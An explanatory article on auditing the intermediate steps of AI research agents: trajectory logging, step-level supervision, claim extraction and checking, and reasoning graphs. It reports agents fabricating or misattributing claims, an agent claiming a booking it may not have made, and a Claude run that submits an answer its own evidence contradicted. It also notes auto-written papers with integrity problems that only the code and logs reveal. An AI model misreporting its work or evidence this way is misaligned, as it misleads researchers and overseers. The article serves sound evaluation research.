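# Evaluating the intermediate reasoning steps of AI research agents

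## What research agents do and what it means to judge their steps

An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a scientific question over many steps. It searches the literature, reads the results, runs code or calculations, and produces an answer or a written report. Evaluating its intermediate steps means checking the work that leads to the final answer or report, as well as or instead of grading that final output. Researchers tried this on school and competition mathematics in 2022 and 2023. By 2026, several groups had applied it to agents working in biomedicine, chemistry and general web research.

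A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how that text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model produces only text. It can write a request to search a database of medical papers, but other software has to read the request and run the search.

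### The agent loop

That other software is the scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop around the model. The scaffold formats the prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tools, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition is met.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern that many later scaffolds follow, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads at its next turn. An action calls a tool, and the observation is whatever the tool returns. In the paper's question-answering tests, Google's PaLM-540B had three actions: retrieve the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given string, and submit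 an answer. On a question that drew on two articles, the model could write down what it needed to find first, open an article, note that the passage lacked the fact, and try a different search term.

Later agents can use far more tools. Ríos-García and colleagues built environments with more than 90 tools, for tasks from molecular simulation to working out a compound's structure from its spectra. Agents also differ in how much they do unsupervised. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes an AI scientific assistant, which supports research under close human direction, from an AI Scientist, which forms hypotheses, designs and executes experiments, interprets the results and revises its theories with some specified degree of autonomy. Either kind can leave a record that others can inspect.

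### What a trajectory contains

A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run. Engineers also call it a trace, a transcript or a log. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) write it as τ = (u₁, …, u_T), where each step u_t = (c_t, a_t, o_t) consists of the model's written reasoning c_t, its action a_t and the observation o_t that followed.

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) records nine fields for every step: its number, its time, the phase of research (such as literature review, hypothesis or analysis), the thought, the action with the tool's input and raw output, the observation, any error, the reason for any change of plan, and the model's stated confidence.

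A trajectory differs from what the agent achieved. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent may end its run by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Outsiders do not always get the whole trajectory. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied mostly commercial products that plan, search and summarise to produce a report. They had to rebuild the trajectories from the products' web pages, and treated the result as a proxy for the process that each provider exposed.

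Auditors divide this record into units of several sizes. A step is one turn of the loop. An agent may reword and retry the same search several times, so *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) groups neighbouring steps that serve one local goal, such as verifying a candidate answer, into a span. The smallest unit is the claim, a single factual or inferential statement that someone can check on its own.

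### A right answer with a wrong step

An invented case shows what is at stake. A biologist asks an agent which pathway removes the protein HIF-1α from cells that have plenty of oxygen. The correct answer is the ubiquitin–proteasome pathway: the cell tags the protein with a small protein called ubiquitin, and a large complex, the proteasome, breaks the tagged protein down. The agent searches, opens one paper, and reads that HIF-1α builds up when a drug blocks the proteasome. It then writes that, according to this paper, the cell tags HIF-1α after attaching a phosphate group to it, and it answers "the ubiquitin–proteasome pathway". The paper contains no experiment on what triggers the tagging. (In real cells the usual trigger is a hydroxyl group.)

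Outcome evaluation scores only the final answer or product. Here the name of the pathway matches the answer key, so the agent gets full marks. Process evaluation scores the steps that led to the answer. The claim about the phosphate group does not appear in the cited paper, so an evaluator marks it as unsupported. Zhan and colleagues would then search everything else the agent had retrieved. They would call the claim a misattribution if another document supported it and a fabrication if none did.

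The flaw does no harm if the biologist only wanted the name of the pathway. But if she orders a compound that blocks the phosphate-adding enzyme, expecting HIF-1α to accumulate, she would be basing her experiment on a mechanism that the agent made up.

### Origins in mathematics

The distinction comes from work on training models, where outcome supervision means giving feedback on the final result and process supervision means giving feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on grade-school math problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured the usual error rate on final answers and also a "trace error" rate, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step.

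One study includes an example, chosen for its bad reasoning, in which a model must work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model reached the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone had about the same final-answer error as one trained on human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but more trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning steps (19.8% against 11.4%). The human raters disagreed enough that the uncertainty ranges for the two trace-error figures overlap.

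In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made the same kind of comparison with harder problems and far more labels. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, and people labelled each step positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral. The dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. Before joining the main effort, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening problems.

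Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model, a model that scores solutions, to predict the probability pᵢ that step i is correct. The score of a whole solution is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, the estimated chance that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give only about 0.60, so a long solution needs a high probability at every step to score well.

To test the reward model trained on step-level feedback, researchers had it choose the best of many candidate solutions. It picked one with the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On about 230 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates for each, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on outcomes. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole difference, but a smaller experiment with identical data also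 favoured step-level feedback.

### From solutions to research logs

Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to stop at the first mistake. This makes sense in mathematics, where a single wrong line is enough to show that the argument has failed. The labellers also had the correct answer, which helped them catch their own misunderstandings. In a research log, a mistake does not necessarily invalidate the work that follows, and labellers have no correct answer to consult.

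An agent that searches for the wrong compound, finds nothing and tries another has done nothing improper; scientists do this daily. Wang and colleagues therefore do not count failed searches, tentative hypotheses, recovered mistakes or tool noise as errors in themselves. They count a span as an error when it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the path to the answer. For example, an agent that puts a candidate's name in a search query is exploring, but if it treats that name as an established fact three spans later, it has made a commitment, and an auditor has to ask what evidence it had. So, unlike labellers of mathematics, the judge of a research log needs to read forwards from a doubtful step to see what the agent did with it.

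Research tasks also often have no answer key. Bansal and Balaji's dataset, which covers drug discovery, materials science, genomics and literature analysis, gives expected answers only for the easy tasks, not for the open-ended medium and hard ones. Anthropic says that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the right answer can change with the reference material.

The evidence for a research agent's claims is outside the text. Anyone who knows algebra can confirm that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 leads to 5x = 2(3x − 7), but checking the claim about HIF-1α requires finding the paper. When the evidence is a computation, the order of the log can hide which results each step depends on. *AgentTrails* (2026) gives the example of an agent calculating a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The agent obtains physical constants, two g-factors and the value of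 a wavefunction at the nucleus independently of one another, then uses them all in a single later calculation. Someone reading the log in order sees a list of tool calls and numbers, and has to work out which number was used where.

A research agent's trajectory can also contain many more items to check than a mathematical solution. Zhan and colleagues had two people annotate 20 trajectories by hand, which yielded about 8,800 checkable units, or some 440 per trajectory, compared with 11 labels per mathematical solution. The comparison is rough because the units include planned actions and parts of the user's question as well as claims. Some logs are also short. The median was two steps across the runs of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that Bansal and Balaji collected.

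It is also risky to apply the results from mathematics to research agents. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers largely rewards correct steps too. They expected this link to be weaker in other domains. The HIF-1α question may be such a case, because a model could know the pathway's name from its training and add faulty support afterwards.

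### The case for judging steps

Scientists use each other's reasoning as well as their results. Another study can start from a mechanism, an excluded alternative or a calculated constant, and a score for the final answer doesn't assess any of these. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the process behind a result determines whether the knowledge is justified and whether anyone can trust the system outside the conditions it was tested in. They contrast today's agents with DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that inferred molecular structures from mass spectra using explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference.

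A research agent's track record can justify trust in its answers only if somebody has checked its answers to similar questions. People can trust a thermometer this way without following its physics, but an open research question may have no such checks. Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued for supervising process for this reason. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had never watched one unfold in space. Ought's example was literature review. A person wondering whether to take iron supplements can specify the question, collect candidate studies, discard those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. Nobody has the true answer to compare with, so confidence in the conclusion has to come from how well each stage was done.

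Step-level scores also help developers fix agents. OpenAI notes in its developer documentation that graded traces give more information than black-box tests about why an agent succeeds or fails. Bansal and Balaji add that scoring outputs alone mixes up the quality of the reasoning with luck. Some successful runs do seem to involve luck. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs in their collection, which came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

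### The case against

Careful step-by-step reading is slow, whereas a computer can compare an answer with a key in a fraction of a second. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step-labelled solutions to very hard mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human work to annotate and review. Wang and colleagues had language models propose the likely errors first, but still needed seven experts for over 300 hours each, an average of at least 45 minutes for each of their 2,790 trajectories.

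A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's claims or steps, can reduce the work of auditing, but the audit is then only as reliable as the judge. Anthropic warns that such graders can grade the same material differently and need calibration against human experts. Long logs are especially hard to judge. According to Wang and colleagues, a model asked to find the errors in a complete trajectory may flag harmless exploration, focus too much on the final answer, or miss an early unsupported claim that shaped everything after it.

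Sometimes evaluators don't need to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues, who helped establish the distinction between process-based and outcome-based feedback, recommend outcome-based feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists. For example, engineers can judge a computer-designed chip layout by its area and power consumption, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expertise in chip layout.

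Anthropic goes further and advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. This advice is aimed at tests that require certain tool calls in a certain order. For research agents, Anthropic recommends in the same guide checking that the retrieved sources support the claims, which does not require the agent to follow a particular path. In the HIF-1α case, the sentence about the phosphate group would have failed this check regardless of the order in which the agent ran its searches.

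## Turning an agent's log into claims and checking each one

Nobody can check the agent's sentence about the phosphate group unless the log contains it. The log's contents depend on who runs the agent. Researchers who write their own scaffold can save everything that passes through it, while outsiders studying a commercial product see only what the provider displays.

### Recording the run

Bansal and Balaji wrote their own scaffold for OpenDiscoveryTrace. It saves nine fields at every step. The thought field contains the sentences an auditor will want to check, and the action field contains both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. Because the tool's output is stored separately from the thought, an auditor can see whether a statement came from a paper or was added by the agent. Some fields can be empty, such as confidence, which holds a number from 0 to 1 only when the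 model's output includes one.

A logged step can have every field filled in and still contain no evidence. In the main runs of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the web search tool was a simulation that drew on the models' training knowledge. An auditor who treated its results as documents would be checking a model's claims against that same knowledge. Bansal and Balaji added 60 runs with live searches of two databases, PubMed for biomedical papers and PubChem for chemicals.

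The error field also misses many mistakes. The scaffold logs an error when a tool fails or a request times out. To find mistakes in reasoning, Bansal and Balaji search the agent's text for phrases such as "mistake" or "let me correct". This penalizes agents for noticing their own mistakes and misses the ones they don't notice. Across the three models, this approach found 688 errors, only one of which was a hallucination, meaning invented data, citations or tool output. The hallucination count is probably low because an agent that invents a citation has no reason to write "let me correct" next to it.

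Bansal and Balaji release full trajectories where the model providers' terms allow it. Otherwise, they release a summary that lists the phases, tool calls and errors but omits the agent's exact words. They estimate that these summaries keep more than 90% of the data's value for analysis. However, the summaries have almost no value for checking claims, because they omit the text that contains the claims.

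Zhan and colleagues rebuilt trajectories from the web pages of commercial products, using parsing programs and a language model to separate the mixed text and links into loops of planning, searching and summarising. They then compared the result with the original page by hand. Grok's page did not show its planning, so they could score Grok on only three of their six measures.

### Hidden reasoning

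Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before each visible message, and the companies that run them usually keep it private. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought from its Claude models. Developers can request a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, they get an empty field unless they request one. These models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer.

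OpenAI has a similar policy. Its developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, explains that for safety the company shows users only summaries of the reasoning of models like o3 and o4-mini. In a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that o3 sometimes returned no summary at all, particularly when the request included tools. Research agents use tools in nearly every request. The reply also mentioned an improved summary system for the later GPT-5 models.

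If a summary of an agent's log contains an unsupported statement, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent or the summarising model made the mistake. An accurate summary can also leave out an important but doubtful assumption.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models and save all the text they produce. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with the full reasoning of its open-weight model and notes that the company's hosted models do not provide theirs. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,243 failed runs from eight open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because their reasoning was visible. They left agents with hidden reasoning to future work, so the study does not cover the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google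 that many people use for research.

Auditors can still check a good deal of a closed model's work by reading its tool calls, the results and whatever it writes between them. But the audit covers only what the agent wrote down, which may be little. Feng and colleagues, for example, tested open and closed models and told every agent to "keep reasoning short and decision-oriented".

### Splitting the log into small units

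One paragraph of a log may contain a finding, a guess at its cause and a plan for the next search, so it can't be marked right or wrong as a whole. Zhan and colleagues use a language model to break each log into smaller units. The model splits the user's question into sub-questions, each stating one condition that the answer has to meet. It turns the agent's plans into actions and the agent's summaries into claims, which keep their citations. It then makes a second pass to fix units that it split badly. The logs that people later audited by hand contained an average of about 155 actions and 286 claims.

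Each claim must state one fact and make sense without the surrounding text. "They offer remote positions" becomes "Google offers remote positions", and a sentence about a job opening in two cities becomes two claims. But the model has to keep a condition with the thing it restricts. "Search for issues within the target module that have the specified label" stays a single action, because the agent never planned to search for all the issues in the module.

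These rules affect the scores because each score is a share of all the claims in a run. If the model splits one false sentence into three claims, that sentence counts as three errors. Zhan and colleagues' instructions also treat statements like "the agent has successfully accessed the product page" as claims, and their judge accepts such a statement whenever the log contains text from that page. An agent that describes its browsing in detail can therefore have a lower share of fabricated claims, because these easily accepted statements add to the total.

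### SCHEMA's claim check

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues introduced SCHEMA, a framework for evaluating agents that answer biomedical questions. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,295 questions. Each agent could search the web and the scientific literature and had up to 12 turns per question. An automatic claim check then processed the saved trajectories. By default, this check covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

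The program first deletes everything the tools returned, leaving the agent's own sentences and its search terms. Otherwise the extractor, the model that picks out claims, might copy a sentence from a retrieved abstract and credit it to the agent, and the judge would confirm it. This step can remove most of a log. In the failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected, tool results made up about 49,100 of 65,100 tokens on average.

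GPT-4o then extracts the claims. Feng and colleagues instruct it to skip plans such as "I should search for X" but to take factual claims from anywhere else, including the agent's remarks about the options in a multiple-choice question. If the agent writes that option B links the gene TAF2 to microcephaly and that this matches the evidence, the extractor records "TAF2 is associated with microcephaly". It also labels each claim with the concept it is about. The program merges different spellings of a concept and groups the claims by concept, so the judge receives all the agent's claims about TAF2 together.

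Next, the program looks for evidence about each concept. It tries four sources in a fixed order:

1. the passages that support the question's official answer;
2. the concept's immediate neighbours in SCHEMA's concept graph, a network of scientific concepts and the relations that papers report between them;
3. a web search;
4. a search of the scientific literature.

It stops at the first source that returns anything.

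The judge, normally GPT-4o again, checks the claims using only the evidence it is given. It calls a claim supported if the evidence states or strongly implies it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if the evidence doesn't address it or is only loosely related. A claim that is partly supported and partly contradicted counts as refuted. A script then converts the verdicts into penalties of 0 for supported, 0.5 for unverifiable and 1 for refuted. Feng and colleagues preferred this to asking the judge for a number because they consider such numbers falsely precise.

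SCHEMA would skip the HIF-1α run by default because its final answer was correct. If an auditor included it, the extractor would record that the cell tags HIF-1α after attaching a phosphate group to it. It would drop the words "according to this paper", because Feng and colleagues instruct it to keep a claim's content and discard the attribution. The judge might then refute the claim if it had evidence that the usual trigger is a hydroxyl group. If the evidence covered only the proteasome, the claim would be unverifiable. Neither verdict would show that the agent had cited a paper with no such experiment in it.

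### What happens to "may" and "suggests"

Scientists use words like "may" and "suggests" to show how sure they are, but the instruction to SCHEMA's extractor is "Strip the hedge, keep the claim". If the evidence contradicts a claim that a drug inhibits an enzyme, an agent that offered the claim as a guess worth testing therefore gets the same full penalty as one that asserted it.

Checking hedged claims stops an agent from escaping scrutiny by putting "possibly" in front of everything. Feng and colleagues warn the extractor that skipping such claims is its most common failure. However, they make allowances for hedging in scientific papers that they don't make for the agents' hedging. When SCHEMA generates its questions, a program counts words such as "may" and "suggest" in the source passage and uses the count to decide how cautiously to phrase each question.

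Rewriting a claim can change its meaning as well as its strength. One of the examples that Feng and colleagues give the extractor involves the paper "Gut microbiota-derived isovaleric acid ameliorates influenza virus infection". The agent describes the acid as reducing inflammation, but in the extracted claim, the acid does this "via gut microbiota". The title means that gut bacteria produce the acid, whereas the claim makes them part of how the acid works. A judge could therefore refute a claim that the agent never made.

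Zhan and colleagues do the opposite and discard sentences containing words such as "may", "might", "likely" or "seems", because they consider speculation unverifiable. Their rules would discard "This approach likely improved performance by 15%", even though the 15% figure could easily be wrong. An auditor could instead keep the hedge and check whether the evidence supports the claim at that strength. One suggestive experiment would be enough to support "may inhibit" but not "inhibits".

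### Stopping at the first source

Feng and colleagues stop at the first source that returns any results, to reduce the number of searches on long trajectories, but the first result may not be the most relevant. One question in their benchmark rests on a passage about muscle wasting in cancer, which reports that cytokines (signalling proteins) activate a protein called NF-κB. An agent might correctly add that NF-κB also switches on genes involved in immunity. If the program stops at this passage, which doesn't mention immunity genes, the judge has to call the claim unverifiable. The agent then gets a penalty of 0.5 for a fact that a literature search could have confirmed.

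The program also fetches evidence once per concept, not once per claim, so five claims about NF-κB may all be checked against a passage that addresses only one of them. And because the web search comes before the literature search, a poor web page can keep a good paper from reaching the judge.

Experts have not checked SCHEMA's verdicts on a large scale, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to say how often these problems change a verdict. They also write that they limit bias by using separate models for extraction and judging, but their implementation notes list GPT-4o as both the extractor and the default judge. Intern-S1-Pro is the judge only when GPT-4o is the agent being evaluated.

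### Checking claims against what the agent read

SCHEMA checks a claim against evidence that the auditor finds, while the method behind DeepHalluBench, the benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, checks it against the documents that the agent retrieved. An agent that accurately reports a mistaken paper therefore passes the DeepHalluBench check but may fail SCHEMA's. An agent that recalls a true fact without a source may pass SCHEMA's check and fail DeepHalluBench's.

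Zhan and colleagues check claims in two rounds. In the first, a claim in the final report must be supported by the documents it cites, while a claim made during the research can be supported by anything in the retrieval history. The program cuts the documents into blocks of 15 sentences and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small model trained to recognise when one text implies another checks these blocks first. If its confidence that a block supports the claim is above 99%, the claim passes. Otherwise the claim goes to DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger and more expensive model. In tests, the small model settled about 40% of claims on its own.

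Claims that fail go through a second round of checking. If a claim has a citation, the program searches the agent's other documents to determine whether the claim was misattributed or fabricated. Claims from the middle of the run are often the agent's own reflections, so the judge compares them with up to ten similar claims that have already passed. The judge accepts reasonable inferences, sensible next steps and common knowledge, and classifies anything else as fabrication.

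This makes "fabrication" a broader term than it sounds, because a claim with that label may be something true that the agent remembered, or may come from a page that the product read but did not display. But Zhan and colleagues tell the judge to accept a claim when the evidence is ambiguous, so some unsupported claims will pass.

### Four types of error

Zhan and colleagues call fabrication and misattribution grounding errors. They define three other types, which cover what an agent does as well as what it asserts:

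- **Intent errors** are failures to follow the user's request. The agent may plan something irrelevant, or silently drop a condition, for example by ignoring "full-time" in a request to find full-time jobs.
- **Propagation errors** are actions that make sense on their own but rest on an earlier hallucinated claim.
- **Noise-induced errors** occur when the agent retrieves useful evidence but neglects it. A separate penalty measures how much valuable material it ignored.

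They calculate the first three scores as follows:

- grounding = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims
- intent = irrelevant actions / all actions + neglected sub-questions / all sub-questions
- propagation = actions based on earlier hallucinations / all actions

If an agent takes 20 actions, one of them irrelevant, and neglects one of four conditions, its intent score is 1/20 + 1/4 = 0.30. Zhan and colleagues report the two fractions separately because they describe different failures. They also avoid ranking systems by a total across the four types, since these measure different kinds of things.

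### How accurate the check is

Zhan and colleagues tested their claim check on two datasets with human labels. It was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, which tests claims against Wikipedia, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which tests scientific claims against research abstracts. The FEVER result probably overstates the check's accuracy, because they used FEVER to choose some of the program's settings and the small model's name lists FEVER among its training datasets. The SciFact-Open result is more relevant to research agents.

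An error rate of about 13% is high for this purpose. Suppose that 88 of an agent's 100 claims have support and the check wrongly rejects one in eight of these. It would flag 11 supported claims, about as many as the total number of fabrications that Zhan and colleagues report for some systems. The real number of false alarms should be lower, since rejected claims get a second round and the judge gives them the benefit of the doubt, but neither dataset tests that round. Both tests measure only how well the method determines whether a claim has support, so they don't show how well it distinguishes fabrication from misattribution.

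Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking reviewed 20 trajectories by hand to cover the parts that no dataset tests. They checked whether the program had copied the web page correctly, split the text properly, judged the actions fairly and traced errors to the right source. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then resolved their disagreements, and the team used the results to improve the judge's instructions.

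In the first of the audit's three rounds, the annotators found problems, many of them serious, in 71% of the units they reviewed. This fell to about 46% in the second round and 4% in the third. The high initial rate shows why people need to check an automatic audit before anyone relies on it. The final figure may be optimistic, because Zhan and colleagues do not describe a new set of trajectories for the last round. If the annotators used the same 20 throughout, the team tested its instructions on the same cases it had used to revise them. The annotators also spent only 10 to 20 seconds on each unit, enough to compare a claim with a passage but not to investigate a difficult scientific point.

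### What the check found in six systems

The benchmark deliberately uses difficult questions. Zhan and colleagues gathered 322 questions from three existing benchmarks and ran two open-source agents on them. They kept the 75 questions with the highest average error scores, 25 from each benchmark. They then added 25 unanswerable questions, which they made by changing details in answerable ones. Only 13 of the 100 questions concern science and technology.

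They gave these questions to the deep research products from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and to an open-source system from Salesforce. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not describe the strongest systems of December 2026. The table gives percentages.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Irrelevant actions | Neglected conditions | Actions based on earlier hallucinations |
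|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not visible | not visible | not visible |

The systems fabricated about 10% to 15% of their claims, but this range is little help in judging which system is most reliable. OpenAI's product fabricated more claims than Perplexity's but attached fewer to the wrong source. The two errors together affected about 22% of claims for OpenAI, Perplexity and Gemini, 23% for Qwen, 28% for Grok and 32% for Salesforce. The type of error still matters to readers. They can keep a misattributed claim and correct its citation, because the agent's documents support it somewhere, but a fabricated claim has no supporting source to cite.

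The systems rarely planned irrelevant actions, but they often neglected part of the question. Salesforce's system, which fabricated relatively little, neglected more than a quarter of the conditions. An audit that checked only claims would have missed this, because an agent's claims can be true without addressing what the question asked.

The systems also differed on questions that have no answer. Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and gave credit if either run was right. Gemini's product recognised none of the 25 unanswerable questions as unanswerable. Salesforce's system correctly reported no answer for 80% of them and Qwen's for 72%, but neither solved any of the 25 difficult questions that did have answers. OpenAI's product got 28% of each kind right. A system can avoid inventing answers by giving up on nearly every question, so a low fabrication rate should be read alongside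 the number of questions the system answers.

At most 1.8% of actions rested on an earlier hallucination. That figure does not include false claims that led to other false claims. To find those, Zhan and colleagues linked two errors when the earlier one logically implied the later one. They could do this only for the three systems that displayed enough of their work. In Gemini's and OpenAI's products, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain occurred in the first third of the run. The links are only suggestive, because one false claim can imply another without the agent having derived the second from the first.

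## Checking how the agent conducts its research

An agent can do bad research even if every claim in its log is true. It might test a drug on four types of cell, find an effect in three, and describe those three accurately without mentioning the fourth. Or it might report that treated cells made less of a protein without ever having measured untreated cells. A fact-checker would accept these statements because the problem is what the agent left out.

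An auditor can't confirm numbers from the agent's own experiments by looking them up in a paper or database. If an agent reports that its method is 91% accurate, the auditor has to find out whether the agent's code ever produced that figure.

### Drawing the reasoning as a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues built test environments in eight domains to examine what agents do with the evidence they collect. In four domains, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to work out something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of an unknown compound, or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed more than 25,000 runs in total, using two simple scaffolds,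 one based on the ReAct pattern and the other on structured tool calls.

To study the reasoning, the researchers sampled 626 ReAct runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each run's log into a graph. The model labels pieces of the log as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of a result) or commitments to an answer. It then draws arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, and from that evidence to any judgment that draws on it. The model has to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the log.

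A program then searches the graphs for certain patterns. If no arrow leads from a piece of evidence to a later judgment or hypothesis, the agent ignored that evidence. If no arrow leads from a hypothesis to a test, the agent never tested it.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms appear as peaks that depend on their surroundings. The agent proposed a compound with an isopropyl ester group, but its simulated spectrum showed six hydrogens at a position where the real sample had three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," the agent wrote. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. The graph of this run has an arrow marking the contradiction but no revised hypothesis. The agent had described both spectra correctly, so checking those statements would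 have found no error.

### How often agents ignored their results

Agents ignored at least one result in 68% of the annotated runs. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26% of runs and never revised one in 71%. They rarely checked a hypothesis with several independent tests (7%).

In 53% of runs, the agent stated at least one hypothesis that it never tested. Untested hypotheses can still have some support. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred from a spectrum that its compound contained an acetyl group, then measured the molecular weight. The program counted the acetyl claim as untested because the agent did nothing further to check it.

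These percentages show how common each behaviour is, but not how much harm it does. A run counts as ignoring evidence whether the agent overlooked one result or twenty, so agents that make more tool calls have more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and tended to make the most tool calls. It ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures are uncertain, because another passage in the same appendix gives 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the most likely to revise a hypothesis after contrary evidence, in 41% of runs compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

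The annotation rules probably inflate the 68% figure because they count everything a tool returns as evidence, including a routine list of files. This may be why agents seemed to ignore evidence most often when they were carrying out known procedures, in 82% of runs, compared with 60% in the domains where they had to work out something hidden.

Ríos-García and colleagues also told the annotating model to leave out an arrow if it was unsure, and a missing arrow can make an agent appear to have ignored a result it used. The model read 20 messages at a time, so it could have missed an agent using a result much later. Three experts reviewed 25 of the graphs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows. However, they seem to have marked existing items as correct or incorrect, which would not reveal missing arrows. A better check would be to have experts draw some graphs from scratch and compare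 them with the model's.

### Model or scaffold?

If agents ignore evidence, developers could try to fix the model or the scaffold around it. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the model matters far more. They gave each model two sets of questions for every domain, one on the facts it would need and one on the reasoning. They then estimated the model's abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

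P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

The researchers used these abilities, the task and the scaffold to predict which runs would succeed. Of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. The paper's abstract gives 41.4% as the share for the base model as a whole, but it is the share for estimated reasoning ability.

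This result covers only whether agents completed their tasks, which they can do while ignoring evidence. The study also compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops. A scaffold that made the agent respond to each contradiction before continuing might have had a larger effect.

A second experiment gives some support to the emphasis on models. The researchers had agents continue from the opening steps of earlier successful runs. When the task was to carry out a known procedure, one or two of these steps were enough to raise the success rate. In synthesis planning and the two domains that involve identifying chemicals, a good start did not help agents reason through the rest. They improved only when they received nearly the whole run, up to the last step or two.

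The study provides little evidence about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, but 41% of its runs contained badly formatted output, which may have lowered its scores. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can work with or without extended thinking, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify which was used.

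### What reviewers miss without the files

When an agent carries out a whole project and writes a paper about it, an auditor can compare the paper with the code, data, logs and result files the agent leaves behind. Reviewers of the 166 papers written by *FARS* (2026), an automated research system, check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output for eight kinds of integrity problem.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what reviewers miss when they see only the manuscript. They built a simple framework, ResearchArena, and had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5.

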